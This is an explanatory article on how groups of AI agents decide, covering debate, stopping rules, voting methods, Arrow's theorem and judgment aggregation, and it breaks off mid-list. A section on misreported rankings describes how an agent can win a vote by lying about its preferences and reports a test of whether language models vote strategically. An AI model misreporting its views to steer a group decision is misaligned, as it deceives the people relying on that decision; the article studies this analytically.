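# Group decisions by AI agents: discussion, voting and shared errors

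## What it means for AI agents to decide as a group

AI agents decide as a group when several language models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question and their answers are combined into a single decision. Each model or run counts as an agent if it gives its own answer and can read the others' answers. The agents may vote, they may discuss the question until they agree, or a further agent may read what they wrote and decide. Juries, committees and electorates have long used similar procedures. Much of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, which studies such procedures.

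Some systems with several agents divide up work instead of deciding as a group. OpenAI offers developers a feature in which a root agent splits a job into parts and delegates each to a subagent. The subagents work on different parts at the same time, so they have no common question to disagree about.

### Why put one question to several agents

The simplest reason AI agents give different answers is chance. A language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy called self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning from one model and keeps the most common final answer. Random errors tend to lead to different wrong answers, which are then outvoted. Self-consistency does not fix a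 gap in the model's knowledge, because every sample comes from the same model.

Asking different models is one way around that. Model Council, a mode in Microsoft's Copilot software, runs a research question through GPT and Claude at the same time. It keeps both full reports, adds a summary of where they agree and differ, and lets the user choose. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a product of the same name. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends each query to Claude, GPT and Gemini, then uses a fourth "chair" model to combine the answers. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that in some studies mixing model families accounted for most of the gain over a single model.

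A simpler option is to give one model different roles. Duke University (2026) recommends a "council" whose members include a subject expert, a skeptic, an implementation lead and a final synthesizer, arguing that staged disagreement reveals hidden assumptions. Roles change what a model looks for but not what it learned in training, so a skeptic and an expert built on the same model may well overlook the same thing.

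### From first answers to a decision

Suppose a company has found a fault in the new version of its accounting program. It asks three agents, A, B and C, whether to release the version as it stands, fix it first, or withdraw it. Working separately, A answers "release", B "fix" and C "withdraw". A group's profile is the full list of its members' opinions on a question, here (release, fix, withdraw).

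An aggregation rule assigns one group decision to every admissible profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes such a rule as a mapping, which can be written as a table with a row for each profile. If three agents each pick one of three options, there are 27 possible profiles. If the rule must name one of the three options in every row, there are 3^27 possible rules, about 7.6 trillion. Most of them are absurd, and much of the work in social choice theory is stating requirements that only a few rules can meet.

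Majority rule chooses the option with more than half the votes. Plurality rule chooses the option with the most votes, even if that is fewer than half. If seven agents split three, two and two, the leading option has a plurality, but no option has a majority. Neither rule settles a three-way tie, such as when agents A, B and C each vote for a different option.

So the company lets the agents read one another's reasons. B has noticed that the fault can corrupt saved files. A, which had taken it for a display error, reads this and switches to "fix". The profile becomes (fix, fix, withdraw), with a majority for fixing. A discussion is any exchange in which agents read one another's answers or reasons and may revise their own. It is not an aggregation rule, because it can change the profile but doesn't specify how to turn the profile into a group decision.

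Researchers usually study discussion in a standard form called debate, in which agents answer independently, read each other's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds, and then usually vote. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) puts the typical group at three to five agents, with two rounds in an influential early experiment and three to five in later work. *ARLArena* (2026) describes one version. Each agent first answers from the task alone. If more than half give the same answer, the system outputs it. Otherwise every agent receives the task again, along with the distinct answers from the last round and the reasoning behind them, and answers again. The system checks for a majority after every round, and if the rounds run out without one, it picks one of the final answers at random. The protocol calls for an odd number of agents to prevent ties, but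 this is only guaranteed to work when there are two options. With three options, three agents can each choose a different one.

### A vote, a judge or consensus

Tillmann found that most systems decide by majority vote, by a judge's decision, or by consensus, which means that all agents, or a stated share of them, give the same answer. These methods can lead to different results when the answers are (fix, fix, withdraw). A majority vote yields "fix", a judge may side with C and choose "withdraw", and a rule that requires unanimity sends the agents into another round.

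Agents can decide by vote without agreeing. *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of debate on legal questions, says that consensus makes agents negotiate towards one shared conclusion, while voting keeps their lines of reasoning separate until the last step. That separation depends on when the agents vote. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had agents discuss for three turns before the first vote, so by then each had read the others' reasoning. If a vote tied, the agents discussed for another round and voted again. Decisions took 3.38 rounds on average by vote and 1.42 by consensus. The researchers conclude that consensus suits applications that need quick answers, but most of that gap comes from requiring three turns of discussion before the first vote.

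A judge reads the answers and the reasons and then decides, and need not follow the count. This can be an advantage if C alone has understood the fault. It also means that the profile no longer determines the outcome, since the same three answers with different arguments may lead to a different decision. Tillmann notes a drawback: a judge with a bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, carries it into every case. Commercial systems use this arrangement too. SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Grok models, describes 4 or 16 agents discussing a query and a leader agent writing the answer. By default the user sees only the leader's answer and tool calls, so cannot tell whether the other agents agreed.

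A consensus rule can require different levels of agreement. Kaesberg and colleagues tried three thresholds: more than 50% of the agents, more than 66%, and all of them. In a group of three, two agents make up 66.7%, so the two lower thresholds coincide if taken literally. Designers also combine consensus with other methods. Tillmann describes a system that accepts a consensus if one forms within a fixed number of rounds and otherwise turns to a vote or a judge. In that study, the judge did better than the vote.

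### When to stop a discussion

A vote ends when it is counted, but a discussion that must continue until everyone agrees has no fixed end, and even good agents can take a long time to agree. If three agents each answer a two-option question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, all three give the same first answer in only 52% of cases (0.8³ + 0.2³). With nine such agents, the figure falls to about 13%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that as the number of advisers grows, some visible dissent becomes nearly certain, even while the majority becomes more reliable. A split among the agents is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

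Discussion does not always lead agents to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested agreement alone. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers, none of which was better than any other. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. In 600 runs in which every agent cooperated, 41.6% ended in valid agreement, and groups of sixteen did worse (33.3%) than groups of four (46.6%). Most of the failures were groups that ran out of rounds. The study used two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger succeeded about four times as often as the smaller. Mentioning in the instructions that saboteurs might be present, when none were, cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Because both models were small, these rates are a poor guide to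 the strongest current models, but they do explain why almost every system in Tillmann's review limits the number of rounds.

A fixed limit on rounds is crude because some problems need more discussion than others. Ruan and colleagues found that three models working together converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on school arithmetic and 4.1 on competition mathematics. A limit of three would waste work on the easy problems and cut off many of the hard ones. The designer must also decide what happens at the limit. A random pick, as in *ARLArena*, always produces an answer, but few companies would want to make a decision about faulty software that way. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents argued over whether a passage of text supported the answer to a query, and the case went to a person if they still disagreed after two rounds, which happened in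 3.5% of cases.

Instead of setting a fixed limit, a system can stop as soon as most of the agents agree, but the majority may change if they keep talking. In the earlier example of (fix, fix, withdraw), B might accept C's point that the fault is in a bought-in component that the company cannot repair. B would then switch to "withdraw", changing the profile to (fix, withdraw, withdraw). A system that accepted the first majority would have ordered a repair that nobody could carry out. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents who answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematical problem, exchange their reasoning, and then answer 13, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, so stopping at the first majority would have produced the wrong answer.

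The remedy from Ruan and colleagues requires at least α agents to give the same answer for β rounds in a row. With α and β both set to 2, a majority for the answer 17 in the first round starts the count, a majority for 13 in the second resets it, and another majority for 13 in the third ends the discussion. They also prove that later answers under their protocol are never worse than earlier ones. The proof assumes that an agent who reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them, but their own measurements do not fully support this assumption. On competition problems, the small model Llama 3.1-8B rose from 3% to 54.4% correct after reading the work of DeepSeek-R1, still well below the 70% that DeepSeek-R1 had scored.

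How often agreements dissolve seems to depend on which models are in the discussion. Ban and colleagues took 651 cases in which their two agents had agreed in the first round and made them continue to the fifth. The agents still agreed in 96.5% of cases in the second round and 96.0% in the fifth. They were two copies of one model answering a yes-or-no question, so they had little new information to give each other. In the experiment of Ruan and colleagues, the weak model changed its answer on 64 of 100 general-knowledge questions after reading the strong model's work, while the strong model changed its answer on 1.

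Waiting for a stable agreement doesn't prevent agents from settling on a wrong answer. In the cases Ban and colleagues studied, the share of wrong agreements fell from 5.0% in the first round to 3.9% in the second, then rose to 5.1% by the fifth. They conclude that rounds beyond the second add noise, but these changes amount to fewer than ten cases, so it is safer to conclude that extra rounds made little difference. The results in *From Debate to Decision* (2026) varied more. Groups that stopped at the first unanimous answer did so after 1.4 to 1.8 rounds on average. When they stopped before the final round, their answers were right in 67.9% to 94.9% of cases, depending on the subject.

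Statistical stopping rules can also end a debate when the agents agree on a wrong answer. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. After each round, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' positions align, but the score doesn't measure whether those positions are correct. The debate ends once the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold set by the error rates the designer will tolerate. The standard test also assumes independent observations, and successive rounds of a debate are hardly independent, since the agents in each round respond to the previous one.

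### Combining preferences and estimating a fact

An agreement can be wrong only if the question has a right answer, and some questions have none. Whether the fault corrupts saved files is a matter of fact, and an agent who denies it is mistaken. How much delay the company should accept to avoid a small risk depends on its priorities. If A speaks for the sales department, B for customer support and C for the lawyers, then votes for "release" and "withdraw" express different interests, and neither has to be an error. The votes look the same in both cases. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describes reading a vote either as a preference for the group to take into account or as a noisy perception of an outcome that is correct regardless of what anyone thinks. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls these two approaches "subjective" and "objective" social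 choice.

Two problems in social choice theory, the study of group decisions, go back to the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician whose 1785 essay founded much of the field. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) recounts that Condorcet modelled voters as having a fixed chance of ranking any two options correctly, and asked which ranking was most likely to be correct given their votes. Condorcet also noticed that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even when no single voter does. The American economist Kenneth Arrow generalised this second problem in 1951. Arrow's theorem states that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking satisfies five conditions, each of which seems reasonable on its own. After this result, social choice theory turned from studying particular voting systems to studying what any system could achieve.

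Theorems about majority voting divide roughly into those about facts and those about preferences. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions with a correct answer, which a majority of independent and fairly competent voters is more likely to choose than one of them alone. The Rae–Taylor theorem concerns preferences. If every voter is equally likely to favour either of two options and has as much at stake as the others, majority rule gives each voter the best chance of getting their way. A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 holds whether votes express judgments of fact or preferences. For two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of vote break a tie.

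Arrow's theorem was developed for preferences but applies to rankings of any kind, including, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rankings of hypotheses by plausibility. This breadth makes it easy to overextend. Tillmann treats agents' answers as their preferences and infers from the theorem that no optimal decision process for agents exists. The inference fails for a test with an answer key, because one can count how often each procedure gets the answer right, and a procedure may score best whichever of Arrow's conditions it violates. Most of the studies in Tillmann's review score agents against such a key, so their results bear on how well groups of agents estimate facts, and much less on how agents with different priorities should agree on a course of action.

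## Voting on ranked options and the limits Arrow proved

A vote that counts only first choices leaves out the rest of each agent's preferences. An option that most agents would accept as a compromise can get the same number of votes as one that most of them consider the worst. Asking each agent to rank all the options captures this difference, but the designer then has to choose how to combine the rankings, and reasonable methods can give different results.

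### Three rules and three winners

Suppose the company with the faulty accounting program now asks seven agents to rank four options: release the version as it stands ("release"), release it with a warning to customers ("warn"), fix it first ("fix"), or pay another firm to fix it ("outsource"). Their rankings are as follows.

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
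| 2 | release | warn | fix | outsource |
| 1 | release | fix | warn | outsource |
| 2 | warn | fix | release | outsource |
| 2 | fix | outsource | warn | release |

Under plurality rule, "release" wins with three first-place votes, while "warn" and "fix" get two each. But four of the seven agents rank "release" third or last.

The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended, gives each option points according to its position on each ballot. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. "Fix" wins with 14 points, ahead of "warn" with 13, "release" with 11 and "outsource" with 4. "Fix" does well because no agent ranks it last.

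The third rule, pairwise majority voting, compares the options two at a time. It chooses "warn", which beats "release" by four agents to three, "fix" by four to three and "outsource" by five to two. An option that wins or ties every such contest is called a Condorcet winner.

Removing a losing option can also change the winner of a Borda count. All seven agents prefer "fix" to "outsource", yet if the company strikes "outsource" from the list, the winner changes from "fix" to "warn", although no agent has changed its mind. With three options left, a first place earns two points and a second place one, so the totals become 8 for "warn", 7 for "fix" and 6 for "release". This effect matters when agents write the list of options themselves, since they may well propose two versions of the same idea.

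### When majorities go round in a circle

Pairwise majority voting is immune to that problem, because striking out one option leaves the contests between the others as they were. But it may fail to produce a winner. Agents A, B and C from the earlier example had "release", "fix" and "withdraw" as their first choices. Suppose their full rankings are:

- A: release, fix, withdraw
- B: fix, withdraw, release
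- C: withdraw, release, fix

A and C prefer "release" to "fix", A and B prefer "fix" to "withdraw", and B and C prefer "withdraw" to "release". Each option therefore beats one rival two to one and loses to the other two to one, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Plurality and the Borda count both tie all three options, since each has one first place and the same number of points.

A system that holds the contests one after another will still produce a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If "release" meets "fix" first, "release" wins and then loses to "withdraw". If "fix" meets "withdraw" first, "fix" wins and then loses to "release". Whichever option is left out of the first contest wins overall, so whoever sets the order can pick the result.

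Three agents can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle. If all combinations of rankings are equally likely, cycles become more common as agents or options are added. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more judges whose preferences follow a standard random model, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses approaches 1 as n grows. In one case of the proof, the upper bound on the chance of avoiding a cycle falls by only one part in 2,304 for every four responses added, so the bound is weak until there are thousands of responses.

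Real opinions are not random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely. The opinions of copies of one language model are probably far from random, since the copies tend to favour the same options. A cycle is also harmless if it involves only poor options and some other option beats them all. Majorities can also contradict themselves without a cycle, when they vote on several connected yes-or-no questions.

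### What Arrow proved

The five conditions in Arrow's theorem apply to any rule that turns the rankings of two or more agents into a group ranking:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every agent prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how the agents rank x against y, and not on where they place any third option.
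- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the others think.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting violates only the ordering condition. The Borda count violates independence, as the "outsource" example showed. Plurality also violates independence, and it violates the Pareto principle because it ties any two options that no agent ranks first, even if every agent prefers one to the other. Letting a judge make the final decision violates non-dictatorship, even if the judge reads the other agents' arguments first, because the group's ranking is always the judge's final ranking.

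A simpler version of the proof, with three agents, shows the conflict. It assumes that the rule treats all agents alike and all options alike. By independence, the rule must then settle every two-to-one split in the same way, whether for the larger side, for the smaller side, or as a tie. In the cycle above, all three contests split two to one. If the larger side always wins, the group ranking is a cycle, and if the smaller side always wins, it is the same cycle in reverse.

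The remaining possibility is that a two-to-one split produces a tie. Suppose A and B both rank the options release, fix, withdraw, while C ranks them withdraw, release, fix. The agents split two to one on "release" against "withdraw", and also on "fix" against "withdraw", so both pairs tie. For the ranking to be consistent, "release" and "fix" must then tie as well. But all three agents prefer "release" to "fix", so a tie would violate the Pareto principle. Arrow showed that dropping the equal treatment of agents and options doesn't remove the conflict unless the rule makes one agent a dictator.

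### Whether the theorem rules out a best procedure for AI agents

Tillmann was wrong to infer from Arrow's theorem that AI agents can have no optimal decision process. The theorem shows that no rule can meet all five conditions, but it doesn't compare rules by how often they find the truth.

If accuracy is the goal, a best rule always exists. It picks the option most likely to be correct given the rankings these agents gave, and no other rule can be right more often on average. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, majority rule is then the most reliable rule if the agents are independent, equally competent and better than chance, and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

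Independence of irrelevant alternatives is also much less appealing when the question is factual. Suppose agents rank three components by how likely each is to have caused a fault, and one of them was never installed. An agent that ranks the missing component first has probably misread the problem, so its opinion of the other two deserves less weight. A rule that satisfies independence has to ignore this evidence when it ranks the other two.

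In practice, designers rarely know how likely each profile is under each correct answer, so they cannot work out the best rule directly. But the obstacle is a lack of data, which experiments can reduce, and Tillmann goes on to say that benchmarks can show which mechanisms work better.

The theorem matters more when the agents represent people with different interests, or when the group needs one consistent ranking of several hypotheses, such as the order in which engineers should check suspected causes of a fault. Even then, the designer can choose which condition to give up.

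### Taking strength of preference into account

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, which don't record how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. Voting methods that use this information can avoid the theorem's limits, provided that the strengths are comparable between agents. In range voting, for example, each agent gives every option a score, and the option with the highest total wins. The comparison is hard to justify for language models, since one model's 7 out of 10 may express the same opinion as another's 9.

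A group can also end up using rankings or preference strengths without anyone choosing between them. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly revise their answers while staying close to the current answers of the agents they observe. Each agent judges the quality of an answer against a fixed outside standard in one version, and by how often it would beat the agents' current answers in another.

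In his example, one agent values the first answer at 6 and the second at 0, while two others value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The first agent has a quarter of the influence and the other two share the rest. Under the fixed standard, the strength of each preference counts, and the first answer wins by 1.5 (0.25 × 6) to 0.75 (0.75 × 1). In the second version, only comparisons count, and even the strongest preference is worth no more than a certain victory, so the second answer wins by about 0.17 to 0.125. The agents and their preferences are the same in both cases, so a developer who changes what the agents compare their answers with may change the voting rule without noticing.

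Vojnović also shows that, in the second version, a Condorcet winner attracts agents that start close enough to it. If there is no Condorcet winner, as when majorities form a cycle, and no two options tie, then no single option attracts the agents. Averaged over many rounds, the group's behaviour instead approximates a maximal lottery, a random choice that no rival option or mixture of options beats more than half the time. For the cycle between "release", "fix" and "withdraw", that means choosing each with probability one third, which is fair but gives a company little help in deciding.

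### Misreported rankings

So far the agents have reported their rankings honestly, but an agent can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the seven-agent example, "fix" won the Borda count by 14 points to 13 for "warn". If one of the two agents that rank "warn" first and "fix" second falsely reports the ranking warn, release, outsource, fix, then "fix" drops to 12 points, "release" rises to 12, and "warn" wins with 13.

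Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that this problem is general. If a voting rule accepts every combination of rankings, always picks a single winner, has at least three options that can win, and has no dictator, then for some combination of rankings an agent gains by misreporting its own. The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options.

Voters rarely know how others will vote, and under some rules it is computationally very hard to work out which false ranking would help them most. These obstacles to strategic voting are weaker in small groups of AI agents, which can often read one another's answers. There are only 120 ways to rank five options, so an agent that knows the other ballots can try them all.

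*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether language models vote strategically, using 600 small elections under five voting rules. In half of them, the model can get a result it prefers by misreporting its assigned preferences. The model sees those preferences and the other four ballots, and the researchers compare its ballot with every possible alternative. The paper reports baselines but no results for language models. A ballot chosen at random gets a better result than honest voting in 22% of the elections where that is possible, so a model would have to do clearly better than that to count as a skilled manipulator.

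The danger seems greatest when agents represent rival interests. Copies of one model answering a factual question have no rival preferences to advance, but even agents who all want the correct answer can have reasons to vote against their own judgment.

### What happened when researchers tried other rules

Developers of AI systems had made little use of these rules by 2024. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems with several agents and found none that voted with full rankings. In 23 systems, one agent made the decision, or in a single case a small group. Another 13 used plurality, majority or consensus, one maximised a payoff function, and 15 had no group decision or didn't specify one.

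The researchers then compared ten methods on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, its harder ten-option version MMLU-Pro, and the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. For each question, ten copies of one model ranked the options without any discussion. Besides plurality, the Borda count and range voting, the methods included four that are common in the theory of elections:

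- Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes.
- Bucklin voting counts first places, then adds second places, and so on until an option has a majority.
- Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat in a pairwise contest is the smallest.
- Ranked pairs accepts the clearest pairwise victories first and skips any that would complete a cycle.

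In the other three methods, a single agent decided, either on its own, after reading the real ballots, or after reading random ones. The table gives some of Zhao and colleagues' results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | One agent alone | Plurality | Borda count | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 60.8 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
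| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4, MMLU-Pro | 46.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4, ARC-Challenge | 92.5 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 |

Voting helped GPT-4 a lot on MMLU and very little elsewhere. The choice among the six rules based on rankings hardly mattered. Across all eight models and three benchmarks, the best and worst of them never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points. The largest gap, for Llama 3 8B on MMLU-Pro, amounts to about six questions, because only 261 of the 1,400 questions produced a full set of valid ballots.

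Such small differences are to be expected from copies of a single model. If more than half of the agents put the same option first, then plurality, instant-runoff, Bucklin, minimax and ranked pairs must all choose it. Only the Borda count can choose something else. The rules differ when opinion splits several ways, which may not happen often among ten copies of one model. Zhao and colleagues did not test groups that mix different models, where the choice of rule might matter more.

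Their other results give some reasons to prefer voting to a single decider. When they replaced some of the ten GPT agents with agents that voted at random, the method in which one agent decides after reading the ballots failed first. Most voting rules held up until about four agents had been replaced, and plurality was among the more robust. Three voters were enough to get most of the gain from voting. The Borda count and ranked pairs were better than plurality at identifying the worst options, so a system that needs a shortlist has a reason to collect full rankings.

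Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) found larger benefits from rankings in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*. They had a single model rank possible answers to each question eight times, then combined the rankings by instant-runoff voting, by the Borda count, or by a rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. For GPT-3.5, this raised average accuracy over six sets of questions by about 5 percentage points compared with an ordinary vote on eight single answers, but the gain for GPT-4 Turbo was less than half a point. About three quarters of the GPT-3.5 gain came from two tasks, understanding dates and unscrambling words.

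Part of that gain may arise because asking for several candidate answers changes how the model approaches the question. Wang and colleagues found that asking for a ranking without holding a vote brought no consistent improvement. But they tested this on a different model and two other tasks, so the result doesn't show what caused the largest gains. Rankings also reduced ties. On a test of common sense, 5.1% of ordinary votes tied, compared with 2.3% to 4.4% under the three ranked rules.

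Later papers, including *AgentCDM* (2025) and *When Agents Disagree* (2026), use the rules from Zhao and colleagues as standard comparisons for their own methods. In *When Agents Disagree*, five agents choose between 49 possible diagnoses. Having so many options leaves more room for disagreement, which makes diagnosis a better test of the rules than four-way multiple choice. On the evidence so far, though, a designer who wants one answer from copies of a strong model has little reason to replace plurality.

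### How discussion could prevent cycles

Arrow's theorem assumes that a voting rule must work for every combination of rankings. If some combinations never occur, the theorem no longer applies, and discussion might prevent the ones that cause problems. This can work even if the agents still disagree about the best option, as long as they agree on what the disagreement is about.

In the earlier cycle between A, B and C, C ranks "withdraw" first, "release" second and "fix" last, perhaps because it thinks a hasty repair would be the worst outcome. Suppose discussion persuades all three agents to compare the options by how cautious they are, with "fix" between "release" and "withdraw". C still ranks "withdraw" first, but now ranks "fix" second and "release" last. "Fix" then beats "release" with the votes of B and C, and beats "withdraw" with the votes of A and B. The cycle is gone, even though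 every agent has kept its first choice and a plurality vote would still tie.

Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that each agent likes options less the further they lie from its favourite, in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur when rankings are single-peaked. With an odd number of agents, the median agent's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. Hervé Moulin later showed that choosing the median favourite removes any incentive to misreport, so single-peaked rankings offer a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as well.

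The original rankings of A, B and C don't fit on any line. If three options fit on a line, the middle one is never anyone's last choice, but here each option is some agent's last choice. In the seven-agent example, all but one of the rankings fit the line release, warn, fix, outsource. The exception is the agent that prefers "release" to both "warn" and "fix" but ranks "fix" above "warn". If it swapped those two, the median favourite would be "warn", which also won the pairwise contests.

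List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion has this effect on people. They measured how close a group is to single-peakedness by the largest share of members whose rankings fit on one line. That share is 6/7 for the seven agents and 2/3 for the cycle, the lowest possible value for three options. The data came from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing papers, spends a weekend talking in small groups and questioning experts, and answers the same survey before and after.

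The share rose after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who appeared to have learned more. Agreement on the best policy generally did not increase, so the change was not just a result of people adopting the same view. But the participants also read briefing papers and heard from experts, and either could have suggested a common line, so comparing answers from before and after the weekend cannot show how much the conversation itself contributed.

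List and colleagues describe how discussing energy could lead participants to arrange the options along a common line. Participants learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then order the three from low cost to low pollution. This depends on one trade-off dominating the discussion. If reliability or jobs matter just as much, there may be no single line, and pressing participants to adopt one would mean ignoring something they care about.

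Another proposal uses discussion without relying on a common line. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025), small random groups each discuss one pair of options and report which they prefer. Under Copeland's rule, the option that wins the most of these contests is selected. In the paper's models, members who feel strongly have more effect on their group's decision, so discussion brings in the strength of preference that rankings leave out. The results are theoretical and assume that discussion does reflect those strengths.

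There appears to be no published test of whether discussion makes the rankings of AI agents more single-peaked. The agents in the two ranking experiments above had no discussion, and debate experiments usually record only one answer from each agent, not a full ranking. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that the human result carries over. In that study, language models playing citizens debated in groups, and the researchers then reran the debates with each agent writing alone, unable to see what the others wrote. The groups ended with nearly the same division of opinion either way. For five of the six models, the difference was no more than half the smallest change that a single group could show.

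Those agents changed sides largely without one another's help, and they might also arrive at a common line without it. List and colleagues accept that people can reach one by private reflection. A convincing test would therefore collect full rankings from AI agents before and after a discussion, and compare them with those of agents that had the same time to think but did not talk to one another.

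## Voting on questions that depend on each other

An agent that ranks "fix" above "withdraw" and "withdraw" above "release" must also rank "fix" above "release". Majority cycles arise because voting on pairs of options doesn't enforce that connection. Majority answers can contradict each other in the same way on any questions whose answers constrain one another, including yes-or-no questions. Judgment aggregation is the theory of combining opinions on such questions.

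Suppose the company puts three statements to a new group of agents, D, E and F. Statement p is that the fault can corrupt saved files, and statement q is that the company should withdraw the version. The third statement, "if p then q", is that the company should withdraw the version if the fault can corrupt saved files.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | yes | yes | yes |
| E | yes | no | no |
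| F | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's views are consistent. E believes that files are at risk but thinks a quick repair would be enough. F would withdraw a version that corrupted files but thinks this fault is a display error. The majority votes contradict each other, however, because most agents accept that files are at risk, most accept that the company should withdraw the version if they are, and most reject withdrawing it.

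Two majorities can't contradict each other, because they always share at least one agent, who would have to hold both views. Three majorities may have no agent in common, so contradictions can arise when the agents vote on three or more statements that can't all be true, even if any smaller selection of them could be. If each agent is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of answers to the company's questions, three agents produce contradictory majorities 9.4% of the time.

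Modern interest in this problem comes from law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes an example by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which a defendant is liable only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each condition then has majority support, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

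Votes held months apart can also contradict each other. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes an imaginary political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to vote in September on whether to cut other spending. A group of AI agents that manages a project for months could contradict itself in the same way, even if nothing was wrong with any single vote.

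### What List and Pettit proved

List and Pettit showed that replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't remove the problem. They place three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every profile in which each member's judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

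The group's judgments must also be complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts). No rule can meet all these requirements if the group has to judge P, Q and "P and Q".

In the proof for three members, one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P and the last accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. If the group rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

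According to *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009), the result also holds if "if P then Q" replaces "P and Q", so it covers the company's case. Later theorems show that, even without requiring anonymity, only dictatorships or similarly unattractive rules remain. One of these theorems implies Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

### When the answers are numbers

The same difficulty arises with estimates of quantities. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity (GDP per worker), its number of workers and its GDP, which must equal the product of the other two.

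| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's estimates of productivity and the number of workers multiply to give that expert's GDP estimate, but the medians (the middle estimates) don't. Median productivity times the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The averages don't match either, since average productivity of 103 thousand euros times an average of 30 million workers is 3,090 billion, which differs from the average GDP estimate. AI agents that filled in a financial forecast by taking the median for each cell could likewise produce totals that don't add up.

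Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 covers both numbers and yes-or-no answers. It says that no rule meets the following six conditions when the questions include three or more that are connected in the way described above:

- Universality: the rule accepts every profile of consistent answers.
- Collective rationality: the group's answers are consistent.
- Anonymity: the rule treats all members equally.
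- Pairwise neutrality: if the group splits into two camps, each with its own complete set of answers, the camp that wins would still win if the camps swapped answers.
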